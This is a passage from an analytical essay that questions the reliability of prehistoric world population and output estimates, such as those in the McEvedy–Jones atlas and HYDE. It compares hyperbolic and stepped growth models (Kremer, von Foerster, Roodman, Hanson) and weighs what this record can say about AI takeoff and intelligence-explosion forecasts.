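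Guinnane notes that McEvedy and Jones give populations for Burma back to 400 BC, although the sources they cite are a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onwards. They assumed that Afghanistan had half as many people as Iran at every date before 1900. For 35% of countries, they used the same growth between AD 1 and AD 1000. When they copied one country's growth to its neighbours, they also copied its error, so the errors cancel less in a world total than they would if they were independent.

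They also adjusted figures to fit the curve they expected. They defended their low world total for AD 1 partly by arguing that it better fit the exponentially rising curve that, in their view, everyone accepted. Guinnane quotes two demographers who call this "a dangerous circularity". It is a particular problem here because a low figure for AD 1 makes growth look slower before that date and faster after it.

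Guinnane's other main complaint is that McEvedy and Jones often estimated a country's population from the kind of economy they thought it had. This weakens Ashraf and Galor's test of the Malthusian link, which used the atlas to show that countries with better technology had denser populations. Part of that correlation may exist only because McEvedy and Jones assumed it.

### What the current database rests on

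People who chart world population today often use HYDE, the History Database of the Global Environment, which Dutch researchers maintain. The website Our World in Data (2026) uses HYDE version 3.3 for its long-run population series. The latest version found for this report is 3.5, from June 2025.

 Klein Goldewijk (2025), in *HYDE data for the Global Carbon Budget (2025)*, describes it as covering 10,000 BC to the present.

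The population totals in HYDE are much older than its latest versions. *History Database of the Global Environment (HYDE)* (2011), a guide for economists, lists the McEvedy and Jones atlas as a main source of national populations in version 3.1, along with Massimo Livi-Bacci's history of world population. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history*, judged version 3.2 essentially identical to the atlas, apart from United Nations data for recent decades and some estimates for areas within countries. Klein Goldewijk's list of major changes in version 3.5 includes new radiocarbon evidence on when farming began in Eurasia and better maps of land use, but no new historical population totals. Because Kremer also used the atlas, HYDE is not an independent check on his table.

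Newberry considers HYDE the best series available from 5000 BC onwards, though he calls the quality of all such estimates surprisingly poor. He reads the data as broadly supporting a shift in growth at the start of farming, with population roughly level before 10,000 BC and rising slowly afterwards. But HYDE begins in 10,000 BC, so the figures for the earlier period must come from another source. Newberry points out that McEvedy and Jones based their estimate for that period partly on how densely gorillas live today.

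The population estimates for 10,000 and 5000 BC are no more certain. Kremer mentions that some researchers put the population in 10,000 BC at 10 million instead of 4 million. If they are right and the estimate of 5 million for 5000 BC is also right, the population halved over those five millennia, just as farming was getting started. The radiocarbon record suggests rapid growth instead. At the rate that Zahid and colleagues found among American foragers, 4 million people in 10,000 BC would have become about 31 million by 5000 BC.

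### Raising the population of AD 1 by half

Kremer argues that growth was speeding up long before the Industrial Revolution, since population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.073% a year from AD 1 to 1600. A commenter on Garfinkel's post objected that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of AD 1 could eliminate such a result. The table shows the effect of changing the AD 1 figure while keeping Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC, 1500 and 1600.

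| Population in AD 1 | Growth per year, 10,000 BC–AD 1 | AD 1–1500 | AD 1–1600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 million (Kremer's table) | 0.037% | 0.061% | 0.073% |
| 255 million (raised by half) | 0.042% | 0.034% | 0.047% |
| 300 million (John Durand's estimate) | 0.043% | 0.023% | 0.037% |

If the population in AD 1 was 255 million, growth is slower after AD 1 than before it when the later period ends in 1500. When the later period ends in 1600, growth after AD 1 is about 14% faster, instead of nearly twice as fast. The acceleration therefore depends on whether we include the 16th century, which makes it too unreliable to build on.

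The extra 85 million people in AD 1 raise the growth rate of the earlier period by only 0.004 percentage points but lower that of the later period by 0.027 points, because the earlier period lasts ten thousand years and the later one fifteen hundred. The two rates are equal if the population in AD 1 was about 231 million and the later period ends in 1500, or about 277 million if it ends in 1600.

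These numbers are plausible. Kremer's appendix includes Colin Clark's estimate of 256 million for AD 14, almost exactly the figure in the example, and Durand's 300 million, the midpoint of a range. Deevey's lower estimate of 133 million would make the acceleration larger. Some evidence favours the lower figures. China, India and Europe account for 119 million of the 170 million in the atlas, and censuses survive for parts of China and the Roman world. If those three totals are right, the world population could have reached 255 million only if the rest of the world had nearly three times as many people as McEvedy and Jones estimated. But the Roman and Chinese censuses don't cover India, so the total for India is much less secure than the other two.

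Kremer's comparison also depends on the starting date, a weakness unrelated to errors in the data. The average for 10,000 BC to AD 1 is low because there was almost no growth at the beginning of that period. If the earlier period starts in 4000 BC, the unaltered table gives growth of 0.080% a year before AD 1, faster than in the centuries after it, whether those end in 1500 or 1600. Growth was therefore slower after copper, bronze and iron had spread than while they were spreading.

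The average population growth rate over the whole ten thousand years is much less uncertain. If the population started at 4 to 10 million and ended at 133 to 300 million, it grew by between 0.026% and 0.043% a year. Kremer puts growth from 200,000 to 10,000 BC at less than 0.00073% a year, and no plausible error in the population figures could account for so large a difference. Population therefore grew faster in the Holocene than before it, though these figures can't show whether farming or the warmer climate was responsible.

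## Steps or steady acceleration: curves fitted to the long series

Whatever the errors in the population figures, the world economy certainly grows far faster today than it did in the ice age. *A note on historical economic growth* describes two possibilities. Growth may have accelerated continuously, or it may have jumped when a fundamentally new way of growing appeared. If growth jumped, farming, copper or iron could have caused a jump, but if it accelerated continuously, they were three inventions among thousands and none of them caused an acceleration by itself. Researchers have fitted both kinds of curve to the long series.

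### A population that becomes infinite in 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They reasoned that crowding slows the growth of most animal populations because the animals compete. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might grow faster. Their best fit was

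population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The expression in brackets reaches zero on 13 November 2026, when the formula gives an infinite population. Until then, the population roughly doubles each time the remaining time halves, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. The date is a Friday the 13th, and Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, thinks the prophecy was tongue in cheek.

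In October 2026, five weeks before the formula's date of November 13, a little over eight billion people are alive. Population growth fell below the formula's rate in the 1970s. That rate, per year, is 0.99 divided by the number of years remaining, which gives 1.7% for 1968, when actual growth peaked at 2.1%. By 1980 the formula's rate had reached 2.1% and was still rising, while actual growth was already falling and has since halved. The population itself took longer to fall behind. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that it was still above the formula's figure in 1994. By 2000 it was about 11% below.

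The formula also fails when extended back to early farming. The table compares it with the population series from McEvedy and Jones's atlas, and with modern figures from 1900 onwards.

| Date | Formula | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 16 million | 4 million |
| 5000 BC | 28 million | 5 million |
| 1000 BC | 64 million | 50 million |
| AD 1 | 95 million | 170 million |
| 1900 | 1.5 billion | 1.6 billion |
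| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| Start of 2026 | 205 billion | a little over 8 billion |

Between 5000 BC and AD 1, population rises 34-fold in the atlas but only 3.4-fold on the curve. If the atlas is even roughly right, population grew much faster in those millennia than it would have on a smooth extension of the later trend.

### More people, more inventions, more people

Kremer's 1993 paper gave an economic explanation for hyperbolic growth. His model combines the Malthusian assumption that technology limits how many people can be fed with the assumption that more people make more inventions, so a larger population improves technology, which then allows the population to grow further.

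Let P be the population and A the level of technology, measured as the output from a given amount of land and labour. If land's share of output is one third, income per person is proportional to A ÷ P^(1/3). Since income per person eventually returns to its resting level, a 1% improvement in technology ends up supporting about 3% more people.

Now suppose that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, however many other people there are, and that everybody can use the invention. Twice as many people then improve technology twice as fast:

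growth rate of A = g × P

Here g is the rate of improvement that each person contributes. Since population grows three times as fast as A,

growth rate of P = 3 × g × P

The growth rate is therefore proportional to the population itself. The solution is

P = 1 ÷ [3 × g × (T − t)]

where t is the year and T the year in which population becomes infinite. This is von Foerster's formula with an exponent of 1 instead of 0.99. If one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500, the one after that 250, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years.

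This model does not distinguish between types of technology, such as farming tools and copper ornaments. In the model, farming speeds up growth only by enlarging the population, which then invents more. Any other invention that fed as many people would have the same effect.

The assumption about ideas can be loosened. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* gives a more general version:

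yearly improvement in A = a × P^b × A^c

The constant a sets the overall pace, b describes how much extra people help, and c describes how existing technology affects further progress. The population growth rate is then proportional to P raised to the power b − (1 − c) ÷ 3. In Kremer's basic case, b and c are both 1, so the power is 1. If c is 0 instead, the power is two thirds, and growth still accelerates, but less sharply. If c is low enough, because the easy discoveries have already been made, growth no longer accelerates. Ben Garfinkel, who wrote the post, found that the model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if one of its main parameters is estimated from more recent data.

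Roodman also offers a deliberately unfair test of the theory. If discoveries get even slightly harder as technology improves, a world with Stone Age technology and today's population should soon grow faster than ours does. It is hard to believe that billions of foragers without writing, cities or schools would do so. He answers that economists count institutions and culture as part of technology, and that a larger population can also experiment with more of them.

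Geography is another problem for Kremer's theory. *Phase transitions and AGI* points out that the Industrial Revolution began in Britain and the Netherlands, although the theory would favour France or Spain, which had more people. Garfinkel adds that China had roughly 30 times Britain's population and a similar level of development, yet made negligible technological progress at the time. This can be consistent with Kremer's model if ideas spread widely and the place of a breakthrough is largely luck. But in that case, population predicts much less about which societies accelerate, and when, than his equation implies.

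### Adding luck to the curve

Roodman, working for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, fitted a looser equation to gross world product from 10,000 BC to 2019. Without its random term, it is

growth rate = s × y^B

where y is world output, s is a constant and B measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. If B is 0, growth is steady and exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to output, as in Kremer's basic case. Any value above 0 eventually sends output to infinity.

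Roodman estimates B at about 0.55. Doubling output then raises the growth rate by 46%, so each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. All the remaining doublings together take 3.2 times as long as the next one.

He explains the acceleration with a small example. Suppose labour, capital and skills each start at one unit and double over a generation. Output doubles too, because the economy has been copied. If the economy also invests enough to double its technology, output quadruples. Investment is now four times as large, so the four inputs triple in the next generation and output rises ninefold, from 4 to 36. If technology could improve only at a fixed rate, as in standard growth models of the 1950s, this acceleration would not happen.

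The random term allows for wars, plagues and lucky breaks, which also affect later growth by changing the size of the economy. Roodman simulated 20 alternative histories starting in 10,000 BC. In one, output exploded by 3000 BC, but in others it had still not exploded by AD 5000. In a larger set of 10,000 simulations, the real series mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles. When the model starts from actual output in 2019, the median date of explosion is 2047, with a 95% range of plus or minus 16 years.

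On a graph of output against the time remaining until 2047, with both axes logarithmic, the data lie close to a straight line. Roodman says that the agricultural and industrial revolutions "shrink to gentle ripples" on it. But the graph spans a 46,000-fold rise in output, so a large departure from the line can look small. Two values he gives for the line imply that output grew about ninefold between 5000 BC and AD 1, and more than tenfold between AD 1 and 1500. The population figures behind the series rise 34-fold and 2.5-fold over the same periods, and income per person changed too little to account for the differences. The series therefore shows faster growth before AD 1 than between AD 1 and 1500, whereas the smooth curve has growth speeding up throughout.

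Roodman tested his model on more recent dates by fitting it only to the data before each date and simulating what came next. When he fitted it to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though each new fit included the growth up to the previous date. Three such results in a row are unlikely if the model is right, and Roodman takes them as strong evidence that 19th-century growth broke with the past. At all four dates he tested since 1990, actual output was low compared with the simulations. AI Impacts likewise finds that growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind the long-term trend.

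These tests begin in 1600, so they cannot show whether farming or metals broke the trend. A similar test for farming would have to fit the model to data from before 5000 BC, and Roodman's series has only one figure for that period.

### Hanson's three modes

Hanson treats history as a sequence of growth modes, each with its own steady exponential rate. In the May 2000 version of his paper, he fitted two such models to 54 estimates of world output going back to two million BC. One adds four exponential curves together, and the other, which he prefers, combines three curves in a more flexible way.

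| Growth mode | Doubling time, sum of four | Became largest | Doubling time, preferred fit | Became largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| No clear interpretation | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The preferred fit combines an old mode, x, and a new one, y, like this:

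output = (x^p + y^p)^(1/p)

If p is 1, the old and new modes are added together. If p is higher, the new mode takes over more abruptly, which suits cases where a new way of producing replaces the old one. If p is between 0 and 1, the change is more gradual, because the two modes complement each other. Hanson estimates p at 2.4 for the move from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the move from farming to industry. He finds this reasonable, since farmers and foragers competed for the same land and labour, while industry gave farmers better tools and farming freed workers for industry.

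Even the more abrupt change was slow. In this formula, the growth rate of total output is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, and the new mode's weight is y^p ÷ (x^p + y^p). With Hanson's figures, farming's weight rises from 10% to 90% over about 2,400 years, between roughly 6100 and 3700 BC. Industry's weight takes about 430 years to rise by the same amount, from the early 19th century to the 23rd.

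Hanson's model has no separate growth mode for copper or iron. Copper smelting began at about the time farming became the larger mode, but on far too small a scale to explain the change. Iron spread nearly 4,000 years later, in the middle of a period to which he assigns a single growth rate. When he allowed a fourth exponential, it fit best around 1730, where it smoothed the transition to industry, and not around 1000 BC. He didn't specifically test for a metal mode, so this is only mild evidence against one.

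The date for farming largely reflects the jump in growth at 5000 BC in the atlas's figures. Hanson attributes the long delay after the first crops to the small size of the early farming economy. This is plausible, because if the farming mode had been doubling every 909 years before it caught up with hunting, then in 9000 BC it was about 4% the size of the hunting mode.

The size of the jump is harder to accept. A doubling every 224,000 years is growth of 0.0003% a year, a rate Hanson gets from two rough population estimates for the distant past and the atlas's figure for 10,000 BC. Growth in the farming mode is 0.076% a year, nearly 250 times as fast. But that is less than twice the rate Zahid and colleagues found among American foragers after the ice age. Most of the jump in Hanson's model is therefore between the ice age and the Holocene rather than between foragers and farmers. In *Testing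 My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor".

Hanson revised the paper in December 2000. The revised abstract describes the same two kinds of fit and the same three modes, but gives each mode's growth as "a hundred times faster" than the last, rather than the May abstract's "over one hundred times". It also changes the possible doubling time of a future mode from weeks to days. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson later put industry's eventual doubling time at about six years, 150 times as fast as farming, which still implies a doubling time of about 900 years for farming.

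### How well the steps predict

Hanson reports an average error of 1.8% for the sum of four exponentials and 1.7% for his preferred fit. His best hyperbola has an error of 10% and reaches infinity in 2004. This comparison favours steps, but the stepped models have more adjustable parameters, which makes a close fit easier. All these curves are also fitted to a series whose early figures could be wrong by a factor of two or more, so we can't use a difference of a few percentage points to judge which describes prehistory better.

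It is fairer to test a model on data that wasn't used to fit it. Hanson refitted both models to data up to 1900 and compared their forecasts for the 20th century with the actual 37-fold rise in output. The sum of four exponentials forecast a 35-fold rise. The preferred fit forecast only a 22-fold rise, mainly because it put the transition to industry as late as about 2060. Its estimate of industry's doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years. Hanson concludes that the models predict growth rates better than dates.

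Growth since Hanson wrote has been slower than either his stepped models or the hyperbolic model predicted. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, according to Roodman, whereas Hanson's published figures imply growth of about 2.7-fold in his preferred fit and 2.4-fold in the sum of four.

### When one fast sector takes over

A population's overall growth rate can rise gradually even if the growth rate of each group within it stays the same. Suppose a region has 990,000 foragers, whose numbers grow by 0.01% a year, and 10,000 farmers, whose numbers grow by 0.1%. Nobody moves between the groups. The overall growth rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by each group's share of the population.

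| Year | Farmers' share | Total population | Growth of total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.0 million | 0.011% |
| 2,000 | 6% | 1.3 million | 0.015% |
| 4,000 | 27% | 2.0 million | 0.034% |
| 6,000 | 69% | 5.8 million | 0.072% |
| 8,000 | 93% | 32 million | 0.094% |

For the first two thousand years, farming barely affects the total population. Then growth speeds up smoothly for several thousand years. Between years 2,000 and 6,000, the population and its growth rate both increase about 4.5-fold. Anyone with data only for that period would conclude that the growth rate was proportional to population, as in Kremer's basic case, even though extra inventors play no part in the example.

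The two differ in their later growth, which keeps accelerating in Kremer's model but levels off here at 0.1%, the farmers' own rate. To tell them apart, a researcher therefore needs reliable data from both the transition and well after it.

The example also helps explain why a fast-growing metal industry could have no visible effect on total output. Iron output must have risen very quickly for some centuries, but metalworking was a small part of the economy. Hanson notes that fast-growing activities almost always slow down once the size of the wider economy limits them. The economic historian Anton Howes, commenting on Garfinkel's post, says that even an astonishing improvement in manufacturing in 1300 might have had a negligible effect on total output, because most of the economy was farming. Iron could have caused a lasting acceleration only if it made farming improve faster, or if metalworking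 kept growing quickly until it was a large part of the economy.

### What Garfinkel, Christiano and Roodman disagreed about

Garfinkel's post drew long replies from Roodman and from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. All three accepted that the early data are very poor, but they disagreed about what to believe given that.

Garfinkel had fitted an equation like Roodman's to the atlas's population figures, starting in 10,000 BC and adding later dates one at a time. In this equation, an exponent of 0 means steady exponential growth. The estimated exponent was distinguishable from 1, but it was not distinguishable from 0 until the data reached about 1750. With data up to 1700, its confidence interval ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. Steady exponential growth therefore described the figures well enough until the Industrial Revolution.

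When he gave longer intervals more weight, the exponent was above 0 for most of the period, which suggests acceleration. But that result came mostly from one data point, the very slow growth between 10,000 and 5000 BC. Without it, the exponent was again indistinguishable from 0 until roughly the Industrial Revolution. The statistical case for an early acceleration therefore depends on the accuracy of the atlas's estimate that population rose only from 4 million to 5 million in those five millennia.

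Garfinkel also warns against fitting a single curve to all of history. If growth had been zero until 1700 and a steady 2% afterwards, the fitted exponent would still be above 0. So Roodman's exponent of 0.55 for the whole series is compatible with one large step in the growth rate.

**Whether B must equal 1.** Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested the strict version of the hypothesis, in which the growth rate is proportional to output (B = 1). Any exponent B above 0 means accelerating growth and an eventual explosion, so rejecting B = 1 doesn't rule out acceleration. Garfinkel agreed, and suggested that he would call accurate data for 5000 BC to 1700 consistent with the hypothesis only if the estimate of B were not significantly below 0.5. This matters for the question about farming because weak acceleration is much harder to distinguish from no acceleration.

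Christiano argued that a smooth curve should be the default because it is simpler. Hanson's preferred fit has eight adjustable numbers (three growth rates, three sizes and two that set how abrupt the transitions are), while Roodman's has four. Extra numbers let a model fit the data better even if it is wrong, and they make any particular combination of values less probable in advance. Christiano added that sharp steps fit the data since 1500, which are the best available, very badly.

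Garfinkel answered that historians' reasons for expecting growth to differ between eras count for at least as much as simplicity. Foragers who keep moving can't accumulate much capital, while farmers can clear land, improve crops and keep draught animals. He also saw no reason to expect transitions between eras to follow a neat sum of exponentials, particularly since American crops such as maize and potatoes raised populations in Europe and China after 1500.

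Christiano thought Garfinkel had often argued against a hyperbola with almost no randomness. Real populations fluctuate a great deal, so the fair comparison is between a noisy hyperbola and noisy steps. Roodman added that any curve fits any data if the leftover errors are allowed to take any form. A researcher has to say how the errors should behave and then check whether they do. If a model's estimates are too low for three dates in a row, for instance, the model has probably missed something. Garfinkel had used ordinary random errors instead of Roodman's method, and accepted that his results might change with a better method.

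They also differed over how much the early millennia matter. Christiano expects accelerations to come after a certain number of doublings, not years. Population doubled about 5.4 times between 10,000 BC and AD 1, whereas world output doubled 6.6 times between 1820 and 2019, so on his view the two centuries count for more than the ten thousand years. He estimated that the period from 10,000 BC to 1500 provides about a third of the evidence that could separate the two hypotheses. That weighting is reasonable for predicting the next acceleration, but it doesn't settle whether farming caused an earlier one.

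Garfinkel thought the regional radiocarbon studies were at least weak evidence against a smooth hyperbola. Many of their graphs show a short, steep rise in population, often followed by a plateau or decline, and the researchers often link the rise to the start of intensive farming in that region. Roodman called this his favourite part of Garfinkel's work and found it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes.

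Christiano was unconvinced, because the supposed turning point comes at a different time in each region, often long after farming began there. He asked whether "intensive agriculture" meant anything more definite than the point at which population started rising, and Garfinkel wasn't sure. Christiano had also fitted curves to simulated populations whose underlying growth was smooth but noisy, and found that two separate exponentials often fitted those well too.

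His objection is a good one. Lima and colleagues' method, for example, can find a break in steady growth, and it found one in Australia, where there was no farming. A rise followed by a plateau is also a level effect, so even a real regional boom would not be one of Hanson's growth modes, which last for thousands of years. Garfinkel himself gave about a one-in-three chance that radiocarbon dates are useless for choosing between the hypotheses.

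Roodman also objected that steps lack a theory. Taken literally, a sum of exponentials implies that every later mode was present from the start but too small to notice. In Hanson's preferred fit, before about 25,000 BC, the farming mode is smaller than the output of one person, yet the equation extends it back to two million BC. To fix this, Hanson suggests that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, or that the chance of discovering one may rise with the size of the economy. Either version makes the steps depend on scale, as in Kremer's model, but with rare large breakthroughs instead of a steady flow of small ones.

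Christiano accepted one argument for a step before the modern era. Total food is the food people find plus the food they produce. If found food stays roughly constant while produced food keeps growing, the total will grow faster once farming supplies a large share of it, much as in the two-sector example. He thought nobody had an equally compelling explanation for a sudden change in the last 10,000 years, when both copper and iron spread.

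## What the record can say about an intelligence explosion

Hanson extended his sequence of growth modes into the future to estimate how fast the world economy might grow next. Christiano used doublings of world output to define a gradual change, and AI Impacts then checked how often past growth had been gradual in that sense. Both approaches use prehistory as a precedent for AI. Other researchers instead ask whether AI systems that do AI research would keep speeding up their own improvement.

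### Dividing today's doubling time by past speed-ups

Hanson assumes that the next growth mode will outpace the present one by about as much as earlier modes outpaced their predecessors. In his preferred fit, the hunting economy doubled every 224,000 years and the farming economy every 909, which is 246 times as fast. Industry, with an eventual doubling time of 6.3 years, is 144 times as fast as farming. He takes a third ratio from the evolution of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years. The hunting economy grew about 152 times as fast.

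Dividing industry's doubling time of about 329 weeks by the three ratios gives Hanson's results of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. At a doubling every 2.3 weeks, the economy would become nearly seven million times larger in a year.

There would be little warning of a new growth mode. In Hanson's illustration, the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the annual growth rate by 6%, for example from 4% to 4.24%. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Hanson admits this sounds fantastic, but thinks a similar forecast would have sounded just as fantastic before farming or industry.

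The figure of 6.3 years is a forecast. When Hanson wrote, the economy was doubling about every 15 years, and he attributed the difference to an unfinished transition to industry. Growth has not sped up since then, and output took 19 years to double after 2000. The table repeats his division with a present doubling time of 15 years. It also adds the case in which forager and farmer populations grew equally fast, since radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado suggest they may have.

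| Past change | Speed-up | Next doubling time, starting from 6.3 years | Next doubling time, starting from 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain growth to hunting | 152 | 2.1 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Hunting to farming | 246 | 1.3 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Farming to industry | 144 (61 if industry doubles every 15 years) | 2.3 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Foraging to farming, if both grew equally fast | 1 | 6.3 years | 15 years |

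A longer present doubling time affects the row for industry twice, because it raises the starting figure and reduces industry's speed-up over farming. Hanson's other fit, the sum of four exponentials, has industry doubling every 15 years and gives doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years for the next mode. The two longer times come from the mode that he couldn't interpret. The two fits use the same series and have almost the same average error, but their estimates range from nine days to four years.

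If foragers and farmers grew equally fast, the change from foraging to farming is no precedent for a speed-up. We could still do the calculation by moving the jump back to the end of the ice age. The doubling time then falls from 224,000 years to 1,700, a 132-fold speed-up, which again gives a next doubling time of about six weeks. But a warmer climate may have caused that jump, and a change of climate is very little evidence of what a new technology would do.

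The forecast also depends on how many past jumps we count, and so on whether copper and iron were growth modes of their own. Going from a doubling every 224,000 years to one every 15 is a speed-up of about 15,000-fold. If that happened in two equal jumps, each was 122-fold, and another jump of that size would bring the doubling time to about six weeks. If copper and iron also count as accelerations, there were four jumps of about 11-fold each, and the next doubling time would be about 16 months.

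The method is worse at predicting dates. If output doubled as many times under industry as it had under hunting or farming, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, and both dates had passed when Hanson revised the paper in 2000. When he counted the doublings differently, he got 2067 and 2075.

### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

In discussions of AI, "takeoff" means AI's transition from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) quotes Christiano's definition, which is based on world output instead. Under that definition, a takeoff is slow if output completes a doubling within some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

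Growth that counts as "slow" under this definition would still be fast, because a four-year doubling means output rises 19% a year. The definition concerns how much warning people would have, since they would see several years of extraordinary economic growth before the one-year doubling began.

The same test works for any period. If output doubles in n years, we ask whether it had ever doubled in 4n years or less before that. The kind of smooth acceleration that economists have fitted to history passes easily. In Roodman's model, each doubling takes 68% as long as the one before, so an n-year doubling follows one of about 1.5n years. In Kremer's basic case, it follows one of 2n years. A failure therefore points to a jump in growth, if the figures are right.

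AI Impacts ran the test on estimates of gross world product and found two failures. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, but no earlier doubling had taken 4,000 years or less. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, with no earlier doubling on record that took 24,000 years or less.

The Industrial Revolution, by far the best documented acceleration in history, passes the test. The later period that comes closest to failing is 1300 to 1600, when output doubled in 300 years after not doubling in the previous 1,200. It passes because output had doubled during the 1,200 years that ended in 1200. Output also fell between 1100 and 1300, so some of the later growth was recovery.

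Both failures fall in the least reliable part of the series. AI Impacts took its figures from Wikipedia, which took most of them from De Long, whose prehistoric output figures are essentially population figures. His growth rates imply that output rose about 1.8-fold between 8000 and 4000 BC, but nobody knows output in 4000 BC to within a tenth. If it was a tenth higher than he estimated, output doubled over those 4,000 years and fell just short of doubling in the next thousand, and the later failure disappears.

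Gaps in the record also make failures more likely. A doubling passes the test only if an earlier one took at most four times as long, but a series with one figure every few thousand years misses any doubling that later reversed. AI Impacts had to extrapolate for the period before 10,000 BC. Output had taken 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion, so at that pace the $1.8 billion needed for a doubling would have taken 45,000 years. A note from May 2020 also describes the spreadsheet behind the test as "temporarily wrong".

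Some failure near the start of the Holocene is still likely, because population grew much faster after the ice age than during it, whether farming or the climate was responsible.

The odds that the next doubling of output will fail the test could be one in eight or close to zero, depending on how we count. Output has doubled about 15 times since 10,000 BC, and two of those doublings fail, which is roughly one in eight. But the two failures are next to each other and may be parts of a single acceleration, and none of the 13 or so doublings since 3000 BC fails.

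### How far the analogy holds

There are very few cases, and people picked them in hindsight. We remember farming and industry because growth was faster afterwards. A forecaster in 900 BC could reasonably have expected cheap iron to bring a new growth mode, but the output series shows no lasting acceleration after iron spread. A fair success rate would include failed forecasts like this one. Hanson's point that earlier transitions would also have seemed fantastic is a good reply to anyone who dismisses his forecast as absurd, but it doesn't make the forecast probable.

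Past shifts were also very slow. In Hanson's model, farming took about 2,400 years to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual influence on the growth rate. It is natural to count doublings instead of years, as Christiano does, and 2,400 years is only 2.6 doublings of the farming economy. If a new mode of growth doubled the economy every 2.3 weeks and took over in as many doublings as farming did, the same shift would take about six weeks. If it needed as many doublings as industry has, the shift would take about three years.

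That conversion assumes everything in the economy speeds up together. People build power stations, train staff and pass laws at speeds that don't depend on how fast an AI system improves. Counting doublings is reasonable if AI takes over such work too, but that is one of the things the forecast is supposed to establish.

Prehistoric growth figures also measure population instead of output. Human populations rarely grow by more than about 3% a year even in good conditions, so no invention could have made the prehistoric economy double in a few weeks. But a company can run as many copies of an AI system as its computers allow, so the slowness of past growth is weak evidence against a fast AI takeoff. The size of past jumps isn't good evidence for one either, because the figures don't directly measure technology or research ability. AI systems could become far better at research some time before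 world output changed.

World totals make past change look smoother than it was locally, because sudden increases at different times in different places add up to a gradual rise. If AI transformed one country or industry first, the change there could be much more sudden than world figures suggested. But many of the regional booms that followed farming in Europe ended in collapse, so they are better precedents for a temporary burst of growth than for a lasting acceleration.

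Farming and metalworking spread only as fast as people could move or learn from their neighbours. But Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a company can put an improved AI system to work on its successor almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Other parts of the economy will stay slow. For example, AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to make the vaccine and give it to each person.

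The most important difference is in how long the feedback takes. In Kremer's model, one turn of the loop between people and inventions takes a human generation, or about 25 years. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that growth can't reach infinity at a finite date unless the time for one turn rapidly approaches zero. Human generations don't shrink like that, so von Foerster's formula would have failed before its predicted date even if birth rates had never fallen.

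The loop through AI research is much shorter, but a training run for a leading model can still last three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If the first turn of the loop takes a year and each later turn takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many turns fit into two years. But if every turn takes three months, only eight fit into two years, and capability is still finite after the eighth.

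Growth can be extremely fast without reaching infinity at a finite date. A quantity that is squared at every step goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. This is faster than any exponential, but the quantity is still finite after any number of steps. Ord calls growth of this general kind important but neglected. So AI feedback could run far faster than feedback through births, but the fact that both involve a loop isn't enough reason to apply Kremer's curve to AI.

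### Arguments from how AI research works

Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Open Philanthropy, 2021) links the historical argument to the argument about mechanism. Kremer's loop between people and ideas broke when rising incomes stopped leading to larger families. If AI systems can replace human workers, including researchers, then extra output can again pay for extra workers, and the feedback returns, but faster. Davidson defined explosive growth as world output growing by at least 30% a year.

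In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation, bottlenecks in production and the difficulty of making AI systems do what people want. They thought most of these were unlikely to be decisive. They considered explosive growth plausible but thought high confidence in it was unwarranted.

The objection from physical limits concerns how long an explosion could last, not whether it could start. Hanson notes that even if a new mode went through 20 doublings, more than any earlier mode, it would last only 40 years at a "slow" doubling time of two years. By then the economy would be a million times larger. Forethought, a research organisation, studied such limits in 2025 and also thought there was room for enormous growth before reaching them.

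Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the feedback is strong enough today. They define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability. Better models help researchers to improve efficiency, and better efficiency produces better models. The acceleration is self-sustaining if efficiency grows faster and faster with no increase in human researchers or training computers. The condition for that is

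s + (h × c) > 1

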